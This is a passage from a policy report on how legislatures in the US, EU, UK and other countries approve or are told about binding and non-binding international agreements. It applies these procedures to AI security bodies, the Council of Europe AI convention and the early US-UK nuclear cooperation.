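The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to consent to a treaty. The Foreign Relations Committee examines the text first, and the Senate can attach conditions to its consent. The threshold is hard to reach. In December 2012, the Senate voted 61 to 38 for the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, five votes short. Other treaties wait indefinitely for a vote. Bill Clinton sent the Senate the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1994, and three decades later the Senate still hadn't voted on it.

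A congressional-executive agreement rests on ordinary legislation, which Congress can pass before or after the negotiations. It needs a majority in both the Senate and the House of Representatives. In practice it usually needs 60 of the 100 senators, because a smaller majority can't end debate unless Congress has agreed in advance to limit it, as it has for some trade agreements. The 61 senators who voted for the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities in 2012 were too few to approve a treaty, but they would have been enough for an agreement of this kind. The United States joined the International Labour Organization in 1934 and the World Health Organization in 1948 this way, so there is good precedent for using it to join a standing body. Congress reserved the right to leave the World Health Organization on a year's notice.

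A sole executive agreement rests on the president's own constitutional powers and needs no vote in Congress. It would be the natural way to make the incident channel with China binding, if the two governments ever chose to. But the president can't spend money that Congress hasn't appropriated, and in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court refused to let a president turn an international obligation into domestic law on his own authority. A president could therefore agree to pass on incident reports, but would need a statute to require companies to write them or admit inspectors.

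In the United States, the executive chooses the route for approving an agreement. The State Department's internal rules, known as the Circular 175 procedure, list eight considerations, including how far the agreement commits the country as a whole, whether it needs legislation, what the United States did in similar cases and what Congress prefers. No single consideration is decisive. Lawyers still disagree about whether approval by a majority of both houses can always replace approval by two-thirds of the Senate. The rule for arms control is firmer, because a statute bars the president from committing the country to limit its armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way without a treaty or further legislation. That statute might cover an agency that restricted military AI but would not cover one that only received incident reports.

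### The European Union

The European Union can join treaties in its own name under Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the member states, authorises the negotiations, then the signature, then the conclusion, which is the EU's term for the decision to be bound. The Council needs the European Parliament's consent before concluding agreements "establishing a specific institutional framework by organising cooperation procedures", agreements with important budgetary implications, and agreements in fields where Parliament makes law jointly with the Council. For most others, the Council only has to consult Parliament.

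The AI Incident Agency would very likely meet the institutional test, because it has a council, staff and reporting procedures. Parliament used its power to refuse in February 2010, when it rejected an agreement that gave American investigators access to European bank transfer data for tracking terrorist finance. The two sides negotiated additional safeguards, and Parliament approved a new version that July. A yes-or-no vote can therefore lead to changes in a text if the other governments want the agreement enough to reopen it.

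Parliament loses this power when an agreement relates exclusively to the common foreign and security policy, on which member states normally decide unanimously. The Council then needs neither Parliament's consent nor its opinion. An agreement can meet this condition even if it also touches on other areas. In 2014 the European Court of Justice ruled on an agreement with Mauritius on the transfer of suspected pirates. Parliament argued that its consent was required because the agreement also concerned judicial cooperation and development. The Court disagreed because the agreement's main purpose was foreign policy, but it held that Parliament has a right to prompt and full information even on these agreements and that the Council had informed it too late. The Court therefore annulled the Council's decision but left its effects in place.

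How the drafters word the agency's purposes could therefore decide whether Parliament gets a vote. An agency that mainly handles reports from companies under EU product rules would need Parliament's consent. Much the same agency might not need it if the drafters presented it as a means of preventing conflict between states.

### Four other procedures

| Country | What brings a treaty before the legislature | Time allowed | Power to block |
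|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | The Basic Law requires a vote if the treaty governs the country's political relations or concerns matters of federal legislation | No fixed period | Yes. The Bundestag must pass a statute, and some treaties also need the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states |
| Canada | Government policy since 2008 is to table treaties in the House of Commons before ratification | 21 sitting days | No. MPs can debate and pass a motion, but it doesn't bind the government |
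| Australia | By government practice since 1996, ministers table treaties with an analysis of the national interest, and a joint committee examines them | Usually 15 sitting days, or 20 for major treaties | No. The committee only makes recommendations |
| Japan | The constitution requires approval by the Diet. Since 1974 governments have applied this to treaties that need legislation or new spending, or that are politically important | No fixed period, but the lower house prevails if the upper house doesn't act within 30 days | Yes. The Cabinet normally seeks approval before ratifying, but may do so afterwards if circumstances require |

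The Canadian and Australian rules are policies rather than statutes, so a government can make exceptions without breaking the law. Both parliaments can still refuse to pass legislation that a treaty requires. The German procedure gives the legislature the most control in principle, although the Bundestag has to accept or reject the treaty text as it stands. An agreement that only organises cooperation between government offices may not need a vote in Germany either.

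### The Council of Europe's AI convention

One binding AI treaty, the Council of Europe's AI convention, is already partway through these procedures. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 and obliges governments to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU, although all 27 EU countries belong to it.

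The convention provides for a Conference of the Parties (Council of Europe, 2024). Representatives of the parties are to consult periodically, exchange information, consider problems and recommend how to interpret and apply the convention. Each party has to report to the conference within two years of joining and at intervals afterwards. The Council of Europe's secretariat would support the conference, and its Secretary General would have to convene it if a majority of the parties asked.

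Once the convention is in force, the conference should pass the four tests for a standing body, although the EU's ability to be a member alongside states is a small complication. Its powers are modest. It can't inspect anything or bind a party that disagrees, and an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it. So after a legislature has approved the convention, other governments can't change it without that party's acceptance. The same rule would make the convention very hard to update.

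#### What the convention leaves out

The convention does not cover national defence. Parties are "not required" to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, but may do so. Those activities must still respect international law and the party's own democratic institutions. The convention also excludes research on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

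SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* describes exclusions of this kind as a usual consequence of having to satisfy many nations. That seems fair, but they greatly weaken the convention for AI security. A military system that misidentifies a target is outside the convention, and a party could also exclude an intelligence agency's hacking agent. The break-in at Hugging Face is less clearly outside it, because a test that exposes people's private data might well interfere with their rights. Even if the convention applies, parties have considerable freedom over how they deal with private companies. According to the declarations listed in Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, Norway will apply the convention's principles to companies, while Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures". The EU will rely mainly on its own AI Act.

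#### Through the EU institutions

The EU needed about three and a half years from the decision to negotiate to ratification:

| Date | Step | Who took it |
|---|---|---|
| 21 November 2022 | Authorised negotiations | Council of the EU |
| 28 August 2024 | Authorised signature | Council of the EU |
| 5 September 2024 | Signed the convention | EU |
| 3 June 2025 | Proposed conclusion | European Commission |
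| 29 July 2025 | Asked Parliament for consent | Council of the EU |
| 27 January 2026 | Recommended consent by 77 votes to 19, with 8 abstentions | Two parliamentary committees |
| March 2026 | Gave consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions | European Parliament |
| 15 May 2026 | Ratified the convention in Chișinău | EU |

The early dates come from the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the signing* (2024) and its later proposal to conclude the convention. The European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* records the plenary vote, and the Council of Europe (2026) announced the ratification. Almost nine months passed between the signature and the Commission's proposal to conclude, and Parliament then took between seven and eight months to give its consent, so Parliament was not the main cause of delay.

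The convention would have been a good test of the phrase "specific institutional framework", because it creates a conference with a secretariat and reporting duties. But according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the conclusion* (2025), Parliament's consent was necessary because the convention covers much of the same subject matter as the AI Act, a field where Parliament makes law jointly with the Council. That reason was sufficient, so the institutions never had to decide whether the conference was such a framework.

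Parliament also paid the new conference little attention. The committees' explanation in the European Parliament's *Recommendation on the draft Council decision on the conclusion* (2026) covers children, deepfakes and data protection but does not discuss the conference. Of four other committees that could have given an opinion, three declined, and the culture committee wrote mostly about creators and education. The two members in charge of the file cited automated cyberattacks and threats to critical infrastructure as reasons to support the convention. This somewhat overstates what the convention can do, since it lets its parties exempt national security.

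The European Commission proposed that the EU join without its member states and try to obtain 27 votes at the conference. If that failed, it would propose letting the member states join as well. It also proposed that its representatives refrain from discussing or taking any position on activities that protect national security, since national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. This restriction would seldom matter at a conference on human rights, but it might prevent the EU's representative from taking part in most of the discussion at a meeting of an AI security body.

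#### One ratification

By October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, but only the EU had ratified it, according to Overheid.nl. It enters into force after five ratifications, including at least three by member states of the Council of Europe. The Commission's plan for the EU alone to take part on behalf of its 27 members would make this threshold a little harder to reach, because at least three ratifications would have to come from the Council of Europe's other 19 members, 15 of which have signed.

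The United Kingdom signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature but has not ratified it. The 2010 Act lets Parliament object to a ratification that ministers want, but doesn't let it demand one. Ministers face no deadline for laying a signed treaty before Parliament, so a government that signs and then loses interest never has to hold a vote. Canada, Japan and the United States have also signed without ratifying.

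*Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), from the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, gives two possible explanations. The first is that signing is easier than getting a treaty through ministries and parliaments. The second is that governments may be wary of the conference, since it would interpret the convention and could gradually create shared expectations about how to follow it. The article also cites the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of binding law but so far works mostly as a signal. Governments get credit for signing while the institutions that would monitor them have yet to start work. Signing does have some legal effect, because signatories must not defeat a treaty's object and purpose before they decide whether to ratify it.

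Jimoh's description fits the convention's first two years, but it may be too early to infer what governments intended. The Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime also needed five ratifications, including three from member states. It opened for signature in November 2001 and entered into force in July 2004. It later became the main treaty in its field, although Britain didn't ratify it until 2011. If four more signatories ratified the AI convention on 15 December 2026, it would enter into force on 1 April 2027, having taken about as long as the cybercrime convention. The conference would then have a year to adopt its rules of procedure, and the first national reports would be due by April 2029.

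### Approving a security body

The convention is fairly good evidence of how long approval takes, but weaker evidence of whether governments would accept a treaty on AI security. Governments had little reason to bring security into a human rights treaty, and the organisation's statute already excludes national defence. Still, because of the exclusions, no legislature had to consider the hard questions that a treaty for the AI Incident Agency would raise from the start, such as who may see a secret test result or enter a laboratory.

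The route would also be different in Europe. The EU could join the convention alone because the treaty overlapped with the AI Act and, like the Act, left out national security. A security body would deal with matters that belong to the member states, so they would probably have to join it themselves, with or without the EU, and many would need votes in their own parliaments. The European Parliament might have no vote if the agreement counted as foreign and security policy. It is unclear whether legislatures as a whole would gain or lose. The Bundestag would vote on the security body, which it didn't need to do for the convention, but other national parliaments have less power over treaties than the European Parliament has.

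How quickly a treaty takes effect depends a good deal on its design. Britain and Germany signed a friendship treaty in July 2025 that covers defence and AI among many other subjects. It entered into force on 8 October 2026, when the two leaders exchanged instruments of ratification in Berlin, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026). That took less than fifteen months, partly because only two countries had to act. The agency's founders could likewise let it start work after two or three ratifications and admit other members later.

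The negotiating states could apply the treaty provisionally, which international law allows if they agree to it. The agency could then open within weeks of signature. But it would have staff, an office and perhaps a few successes before most legislatures had voted, and a parliament that disliked the treaty would have to close a working agency rather than decline to create one.

Amendments present a similar choice. If all members had to accept every change, as under the AI convention, national legislatures would keep control, but the agency might still be using its first definition of an incident years after advances in AI had made it outdated. The founders could instead let the council update the definition itself, but legislatures would then have to decide at the outset how much authority to hand over.

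Governments that find the approval of a binding agreement too slow can use a memorandum, which normally needs no legislative vote. A memorandum may be enough for exchanging warnings or test results, but the AI Incident Agency's inspections and compulsory reports would still need legislation.

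## Non-binding arrangements and what legislatures are told

A memorandum normally needs no vote, so legislators can influence it only if someone tells them it exists. A US statute requires the executive to report the more important non-binding texts to Congress. Britain has no such law. The European Commission has promised to inform the European Parliament, but has not committed to a deadline.

### How to tell a memorandum from a treaty

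Since lawyers go mainly by the wording, British drafters keep a separate vocabulary for each type of text:

| In a treaty | In a British memorandum |
|---|---|
| "shall" | "will" |
| "Parties" | "Participants" |
| "agree" | "decide" or "intend" |
| "enter into force" | "come into effect" |

The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* on the Technology Prosperity Deal with Britain follows this convention and calls the two governments "Participants". The UK–Ukraine *Joint Declaration of Intent* mostly uses "will", but in a passage about data and other assets it calls each country a "Party", as a treaty would. The inconsistency hardly matters, because the declaration ends by disclaiming any legal obligation, so a court would have almost no basis for finding it to be a treaty.

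A text that uses mandatory wording and has no such disclaimer is much harder to classify. In December 1990 the foreign ministers of Bahrain and Qatar signed the minutes of a meeting about their territorial dispute. Bahrain's minister later said that he had never intended a binding agreement, and that his country's constitution required legislation for a treaty about territory. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1994 that the minutes were still a treaty, because they listed commitments that the two governments had accepted. It held that a minister who had signed such a text could not say afterwards that he had meant only a political statement.

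Kenya and Somalia signed a memorandum of understanding about their maritime boundary in April 2009. The memorandum provided that it "shall enter into force" on signature. Somalia's parliament voted to reject it that August, and Somalia later argued that it had needed ratification. In 2017 the International Court of Justice held that the memorandum was a valid treaty and had been binding since the ministers signed it, four months before the parliament's vote.

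These judgments are relevant to the invented note between Maren and Tolva, in which two interior ministers told their engineers to report AI incidents within 24 hours. If the note used the wording "shall report", took effect on signature and had no disclaimer, either country could later argue that it was a treaty. The argument might fail because interior ministers, unlike foreign ministers, do not automatically have the authority to bind their state. But neither parliament would have known in advance that the question could arise.

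Registration is another clue to whether a text is binding. The UN Charter requires members to register their treaties with the UN Secretariat, so a government that registers a text probably considers it binding. However, governments sometimes forget to register treaties, and sometimes one side registers a text over the other's objection, as Qatar did with the 1990 minutes. The Court held in that case that an agreement can be binding even if it isn't registered.

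Close allies can disagree about whether a text is binding. In the 1980s and early 1990s, American officials regarded many defence memoranda with Britain as binding, while British officials did not. Such disagreements matter to legislatures because each country applies its approval and reporting rules according to its own reading of the text.

The US–China understanding on AI incidents is almost certainly non-binding. Each government issued its own statement, and neither has published a signed text. Under long-standing US regulations, a text that lacks "precision and specificity" does not count as a binding agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service (2023), which advises Congress. A promise to set up a channel, with no further detail, would probably not meet that standard.

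### The American duty to report

The American rules began after a Senate subcommittee created in 1969 found that the executive had made various agreements on military bases and military assistance without telling Congress. In 1972 Congress passed the Case-Zablocki Act, which required the Secretary of State to send Congress the text of every binding international agreement other than a treaty within 60 days of its entry into force.

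The Act did not cover non-binding texts for fifty years. Congress extended it to some of them, called "qualifying non-binding instruments", through the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2023, and the change took effect in September 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), a text qualifies if it "could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact" on American foreign policy. It also qualifies if the chair or ranking member (the most senior member from the minority party) of either foreign affairs committee in Congress writes to the Secretary of State about it.

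Under the State Department's regulation, the factors for judging a text's significance include how much it matters to relations with another country, whether it affects the rights of people in the United States, whether it creates a new commitment or risk for the whole nation, and whether Congress or the public is interested in it.

A non-binding text then goes through these steps:

1. The agency that negotiated it decides whether it is significant. Unlike with a binding agreement, the agency doesn't need the State Department's permission before signing.
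2. If the agency thinks the text qualifies, it has 15 days to send it to the State Department with an account of the legal authority for it.
3. The Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs approves a monthly list for Congress, under the State Department's rule of 2023.
4. The department reports the text to congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees in the month after the governments finalise it, and again in the month after it becomes operative.
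5. The department publishes the text within 120 days of its becoming operative, unless an exemption applies, for instance because the text is classified.

The reports to Congress must be unclassified but may have a classified annex, according to a summary in the Congressional Record (2022). The annex lets Congress learn of secret material without making it public. None of the steps gives Congress a vote, and most of what it receives has already been signed.

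The largest gap is for defence and intelligence. The Act excludes any non-binding instrument made under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or an intelligence agency. The Congressional Research Service notes that some legal scholars think this excludes a considerable number of texts. The exclusion depends on whose authority officials used, not on the subject. The State Department reported a multilateral political understanding on the responsible military use of AI, presumably because its own diplomats had handled it. If the Pentagon had made much the same commitments under its own authority, they could have stayed out of the monthly reports.

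### Two AI arrangements under the Act

The United States and Britain signed a memorandum on 1 April 2024 to develop tests for the most advanced AI models together, and it took effect immediately, according to the law firm Akin (2024). The American testing institute belongs to the Commerce Department, so the defence exclusion doesn't apply. On balance the memorandum should have qualified, because it involved a close ally and a technology in which Congress and the public were plainly interested, although it created no great risk for the nation and needed no change in the law. Both reports to Congress would then have been due in May 2024, and publication by 30 July.

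Commerce officials were the first to judge that question, however, and they could reasonably have regarded the memorandum as a technical arrangement between two laboratories. The Congressional Research Service doesn't include it among its examples of reported texts, although these are only a selection. Looking for it in the published files would be slow. The State Department posts non-binding texts in monthly batches and their legal authorities in a separate set, and by April 2026 there were 54 files with no way to search across them.

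The incident channel with China is more obviously significant. It concerns the most important rivalry in American foreign policy, and Bessent's Treasury led the talks, so the Pentagon's exclusion probably doesn't apply either. If the two sides finalised the understanding in September 2026, the State Department had to report it to Congress by the end of October. The Congressional Research Service reviewed the published lists of legal authorities on 22 September, two days before China disclosed the dialogue's first session. The lists then went no further than July, so they could not have included the understanding.

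The deadline for publication is less clear. If the understanding became operative on 25 September, when the White House announced it, the 120 days end on 23 January 2027. But a channel arguably becomes operative only when officials can send something through it, in which case the period had probably not begun by late November.

It is also unclear whether an "instrument" exists at all. The Act requires officials to write down the substance of binding oral agreements, but has no explicit requirement for non-binding ones. If Bessent and He Lifeng settled the matter in conversation and each side then wrote its own press statement, the State Department could say that it has nothing to send. The Shenzhen understanding on AI in military decisions, which the public knows mainly from a television interview, is even more likely to fall into this gap.

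A senior member of either committee could make the executive disclose an arrangement by requesting it in a letter. In April 2025 the ranking member of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee wrote to ask for the arrangements under which El Salvador was detaining people whom the United States had removed, and the State Department included the diplomatic notes in its May report. This power matters to the minority party, which normally can't make the executive hand over anything. But members can only request arrangements they have heard of, and the senator knew about these because the Secretary of State had announced them.

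Other AI work would probably stay outside the Act. The Pentagon's non-binding arrangements under AUKUS are one example, and the military crisis channel with China could be another if defence officials set it up under their own authority.

### How well the reporting works

GAO, the audit office of Congress, checked the first 18 months of the new system, from October 2023 to March 2025. Its *International Commitments* (2026) compares the dates of all 311 unclassified agreements and instruments that the State Department reported in that period with the dates on which it reported them. The department reported 90 of them late, by an average of 2.3 monthly reports. One agreement that officials concluded in early November 2024 reached Congress at the end of March 2025.

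The department reported 25 percent of the non-binding texts late, compared with 30 percent of the binding agreements. From a sample of 156 texts, the auditors estimated that the department had published all the non-binding texts it was required to publish, 78 percent of them on time.

These figures cover only the texts that agencies reported. The auditors didn't look for unreported texts, and they found that the State Department had no good way of noticing them either. Its monthly request tells agencies to reply only if they have something to report, so the department can't tell whether an agency that doesn't reply has nothing to report or has forgotten. GAO recommended occasionally asking agencies to confirm that they had sent everything. The department refused, calling this unreasonable. That objection seems weak, since the auditors suggested that asking once a year would be enough.

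Congress also gets little explanation of the legal authority for non-binding texts. The department used one standard paragraph for them, which cites the president's power under Article II of the Constitution to represent the nation in foreign affairs. It had never asked the agencies for anything more specific. Article II may often be the right answer, but a committee can't tell from the standard paragraph whether anyone considered the question in a particular case.

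In 1988–89 and again in 2005–07, Congress cut off funds for implementing agreements that it received late, but those restrictions have expired. Until recently, people outside Congress could do little about missing texts. The publisher of Lawfare, an online magazine on national security law, has now sued the State Department for publishing texts late or not at all. On 31 August 2026 a federal court let most of the case proceed, reasoning that a plaintiff is injured if the government withholds information that a statute requires it to publish. A victory would help with texts that the Act covers, but not with the defence and intelligence ones.

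### Britain

No British statute requires ministers to lay a memorandum before Parliament or to tell Parliament that it exists. The gap is partly a historical accident. In 1924 Arthur Ponsonby, a junior foreign minister, promised that the government would lay treaties before Parliament for 21 days before ratifying them. He also wanted Parliament to supervise other serious international undertakings, even those without a signed document. The 2010 Act wrote the promise about treaties into law but did not cover these other undertakings.

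For example, the 2010 Act didn't apply to the Rwanda asylum policy for its first 20 months. Britain and Rwanda set up the policy in April 2022 through a memorandum that was explicitly not binding in international law. The government published the memorandum, but neither House had a statutory opportunity to object to it. That October, the Lords International Agreements Committee complained that ministers had avoided the scrutiny a treaty would receive by using a memorandum for a policy with serious consequences for human rights. After the Supreme Court ruled the policy unlawful in November 2023, ministers replaced the memorandum with a treaty, which allowed the Lords to vote on it in January 2024.

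The Lords committee has asked ministers to publish significant memoranda and draw them to Parliament's attention. The Commons Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee was also concerned about these memoranda in its 2024 inquiry. Ministers have refused to accept a general duty. They argue mainly that departments make a great many memoranda, most are routine, and none creates legal obligations. They would rather decide case by case which ones to mention.

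The weak point in the ministers' position is that the people who would have to answer for a memorandum also decide whether it deserves attention. Most memoranda are routine, so sending all of them to Parliament would bury the important ones. The American definition avoids this by covering only significant texts, and a British version could also let a committee chair ask for others.

The government has so far been fairly open about its AI arrangements. It announced the memorandum with Australia and the renewed partnership with Canada, and MPs can question ministers about both. But governments like to announce partnerships, and a minister would have much less reason to announce an embarrassing one. A memorandum between Britain and the United States can also be important enough that American law requires its publication, even though British ministers have no duty to show it to MPs.

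### The European Union

In the EU, the main legal dispute over non-binding texts has been about which part of the executive may approve them. In 2013, without the Council's approval, the Commission signed an addendum to a memorandum with Switzerland, providing for a Swiss financial contribution to Croatia, the EU's newest member. The Commission argued that representing the EU abroad was its job and that the addendum was not binding, but the Council took it to court.

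The European Court of Justice sided with the Council in July 2016, in Case C-660/13. The judges reasoned that deciding to sign even a non-binding text means judging where the EU's interests lie and what compromises to accept, and that the treaties give such policy decisions to the Council. So the Commission can negotiate such a text but needs the Council's approval before signing it. The same reasoning could apply if the Commission's AI Office wanted to sign a memorandum with a foreign testing institute, although the Commission might argue that a purely technical arrangement involves no policy choice.

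The judgment gave the European Parliament nothing. Article 218, which provides for its consent to many treaties, doesn't apply to non-binding texts, so Parliament has had to bargain for information. The result is in a new framework agreement with the Commission, which the European Parliament (2026) approved on 11 March. The two kinds of text get quite different treatment:

| | Binding agreements | Non-binding agreements |
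|---|---|---|
| What the Commission must do | Inform Parliament "immediately and fully" at all stages, including the negotiating directives | "Inform Parliament" when it negotiates and concludes them |
| Timing | Early enough for Parliament to express a view and for the Commission to take account of it | None specified |

A brief notice after signature might satisfy the duty for non-binding texts, although the words "negotiates and concludes" suggest that Parliament should be informed earlier. Only the Commission has made this promise, and it doesn't bind the Council or the member states, which are responsible for much of what an AI security body would do.

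Parliament's position is weaker still on security and defence partnerships, the political documents through which the EU cooperates with friendly countries. By January 2026 the EU had eight, all signed since May 2024, with partners including Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea. The European Parliament's *Report on EU strategic defence and security partnerships* (2026), which its defence committee adopted by 25 votes to 6, asks the EU's diplomatic service to report regularly on how the partnerships are working and on current or planned negotiations. The committee also wanted milestones with target dates.

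These requests are modest. The committee wanted the EU to sign more partnerships, and it didn't claim a right to approve them or complain that anyone had bypassed it. It also called for secure channels to share information with partners about cyberattacks and other hostile activity. Such a channel might be the beginning of a standing body, but the committee asked only for reports on its progress, not for a say in whether it should exist.

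### How common non-binding agreements are

Nobody knows how many non-binding agreements governments have made, because few have kept a central record. The best attempt to count the American ones is *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (2023), by the law professors Curtis Bradley, Jack Goldsmith and Oona Hathaway. They built two databases, one of joint statements and communiqués and the other of more formal texts such as memoranda, which together hold more than three thousand agreements. The paper also compares the American rules with practice and proposals for reform in other countries.

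They concluded that non-binding agreements had become more common and increasingly overshadowed both treaties and binding executive agreements. Some of the most consequential American commitments of recent years were wholly or largely non-binding. The executive had not collected them centrally or reported them systematically to Congress.

The count is better evidence of the lack of records than of the rate of growth. Researchers can only count the texts they find, and recent ones are easier to find than old ones. The count also gives a communiqué that repeats familiar phrases the same weight as a detailed memorandum. Still, three thousand is a large number of texts to have gone unreported under a law that had been in force since 1972.

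More recent practice fits their account. The Congressional Research Service's list of non-binding texts includes a memorandum of understanding that the United States and Iran signed in Islamabad in June 2026. If governments will use a memorandum for relations between those two countries, they will probably use one for AI.

### Is informality a way of avoiding scrutiny?

Governments defend non-binding texts as quick, discreet and easy to revise. The political scientist Charles Lipson gave these reasons in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991) and added that governments also want to avoid the political obstacles of ratification. American diplomats came close to giving this last reason themselves in a 2025 submission to the UN's International Law Commission, when they praised such texts for allowing cooperation with "minimal procedural or other requirements".

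Speed is a weaker argument for non-binding arrangements than it looks, because an agreement that skips the legislature is fast whether or not it is binding. Britain and the United States signed their testing memorandum five months after the AI summit it grew out of, which was faster than most treaties. But the binding agreements on the hotline and the nuclear centres also took effect as soon as they were signed.

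Secrecy is a better argument for non-binding arrangements. Publishing a warning about how to make a model help with an attack could be dangerous, and governments don't have to register a non-binding text with the UN. But governments can keep information from the public and still give it to the legislature, as the United States does with the classified annex to its reports.

Easy revision seems the most convincing reason to make an arrangement non-binding, at least for AI. A definition of an AI incident written in 2024 might not have covered hundreds of agents breaking into another company's servers, and engineers need to be able to change their tests when the models change. But a government can drop a non-binding arrangement as easily as it can amend it. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was non-binding, and Donald Trump left it in 2018 without asking Congress.

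Legislatures do sometimes scrutinise non-binding texts, as Congress did with that deal. Before the negotiators had finished, it passed a law giving itself time to review whatever they agreed, binding or not. Opponents then failed to get the 60 votes they needed in the Senate to bring a resolution of disapproval to a vote. But Congress had been arguing about Iran for years and knew that the negotiations were under way. A small memorandum between two testing institutes doesn't attract that kind of attention, and neither would a later note that turned the arrangement into an incident centre.

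So far, the charge that governments use informal agreements to avoid scrutiny applies only partly to the AI arrangements. Most of them commit governments to so little that a parliamentary vote would be a waste of time, and ministers who used a memorandum rather than a treaty to set up a staff exchange were probably not trying to avoid a vote. The charge would be much stronger if a memorandum set deadlines for reporting incidents, authorized a joint office to issue alerts, or specified which foreign officials could see a company's unreleased model.

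The arguments for informality weigh against requiring a vote, but they do little to justify not informing the legislature, because a government can report a text and each revision after signing without losing any speed. However, a legislature told this late can do little except question ministers or refuse money, and many of the AI arrangements cost too little for a refusal to matter.

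## The nuclear precedent, from the Quebec Agreement to the 1958 agreement

Britain and the United States set up nuclear cooperation first in secret and later with legislative backing. In 1943 their leaders created a joint committee on the atomic bomb without telling Congress or Parliament, and most of the cooperation ended within about three years. In 1958 the two countries signed a new agreement the day after a change in American law allowed it. It is still in force. People who want legislatures to vote early on AI security bodies could fairly cite this contrast, although much else changed between 1943 and 1958.

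### The Combined Policy Committee

Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943 to pool their countries' work on the atomic bomb, which the British code-named "Tube Alloys". The two governments promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else "without each other's consent", according to the text in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943). Neither would pass information to a third country unless both agreed. Churchill also gave up any post-war industrial benefit beyond what the American president considered fair.

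The leaders set up a Combined Policy Committee in Washington with three American members, two British and one Canadian. It had to agree the programme of work in the two countries, keep the project under review, allocate scarce materials and plant, and settle questions about what the agreement meant. Canada had a seat although it had not signed. Churchill sent the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, a copy of the text for his "most secret information" (Churchill Archives Centre, 1943).

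The committee had member states, regular work and tasks it could fail at. Its continuing mandate was the only doubtful point, because the agreement's stated purpose was to finish the bomb. In a September 1944 note, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home, that full collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat until both sides decided to end it. The American copy was lost for years among Roosevelt's naval papers, apparently because someone thought "tube alloys", the code name for the bomb project, had to do with ships.

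The consent clause worked during the war. In July 1945 the British representatives recorded their government's agreement to the use of the bomb against Japan at a meeting of the committee. Secrecy was easy to justify while Germany might have been building a bomb, but it continued long after the war. Britain published the agreement in 1954, eleven years after it took effect, according to the treaty record in UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration* (1943).

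### How Congress cut off British access

In November 1945 Harry Truman, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King signed a short memorandum in favour of "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. They soon disagreed about what this meant. Attlee wanted American help with the large reactors that Britain planned to build. Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science and that nobody had told him otherwise when he signed, according to Arneson, the State Department's atomic energy adviser (*Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*). Attlee complained that the Americans would not even let cooperation continue "by administrative action", according to Papers Past's *Control of Atomic Weapons*. In April 1946 the committee gave up trying to resolve the dispute.

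Meanwhile, Congress was writing a law to put American atomic energy under civilian control, and the administration did not tell Congress about the Quebec Agreement. The Atomic Energy Act, often called the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, became law on 1 August 1946. It prohibited exchanges with other countries about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective safeguards existed, and it imposed strict secrecy on weapons data. It made no exception for Britain and Canada, which had helped to build the bomb. In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided that Britain would build its own bomb, and they told Parliament sixteen months later.

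Even after the Act passed, the administration was in no hurry to tell Congress about the wartime agreements. In February 1947 Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, assured the British and Canadians that he would try to warn them "if it became necessary" to inform congressional committees, according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1947). Donald Maclean, a Soviet agent, was one of the British officials who handled those minutes, so Moscow may have known more about the committee's business than Congress did.

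Congressional leaders learned of the agreement that May. Two senior Republican senators, Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper, were appalled that a foreign government appeared to have a veto over the American bomb. By December the administration was briefing them and the rest of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy on its plans for new talks. The response was "entirely sympathetic", according to a telegram from the State Department's second-ranking official (Lovett (1947), in *The Acting Secretary of State to the Secretary of State, in London*). The administration also needed a deal because it was running short of uranium and Britain held a large stock.

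The result, in January 1948, was a minute of the Combined Policy Committee called a *modus vivendi* (a working arrangement). It replaced the Quebec Agreement, ended the consent clause and kept the committee. The United States got all the uranium ore from the Belgian Congo for two years, and the governments agreed to exchange information in nine areas, as far as their laws allowed. In his prepared remarks to the Joint Committee, Lovett explained that this kind of arrangement did not need the Senate's approval, but that it also differed from the wartime arrangements "of no definable status" (Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*). Congress never voted on it, but congressional leaders knew about the talks in time to influence them, and they helped to end Britain's veto rather than to restore British access.

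### The 1958 agreement

Britain successfully tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. Both events made American leaders keener to cooperate. Congress then amended the atomic energy law to let the president share weapon designs and nuclear materials with an ally that had already made substantial progress on its own weapons, a condition that only Britain met. President Eisenhower signed the amendment on 2 July 1958, and the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement the next day. The agreement entered into force on 4 August, after Congress had a month to review it.

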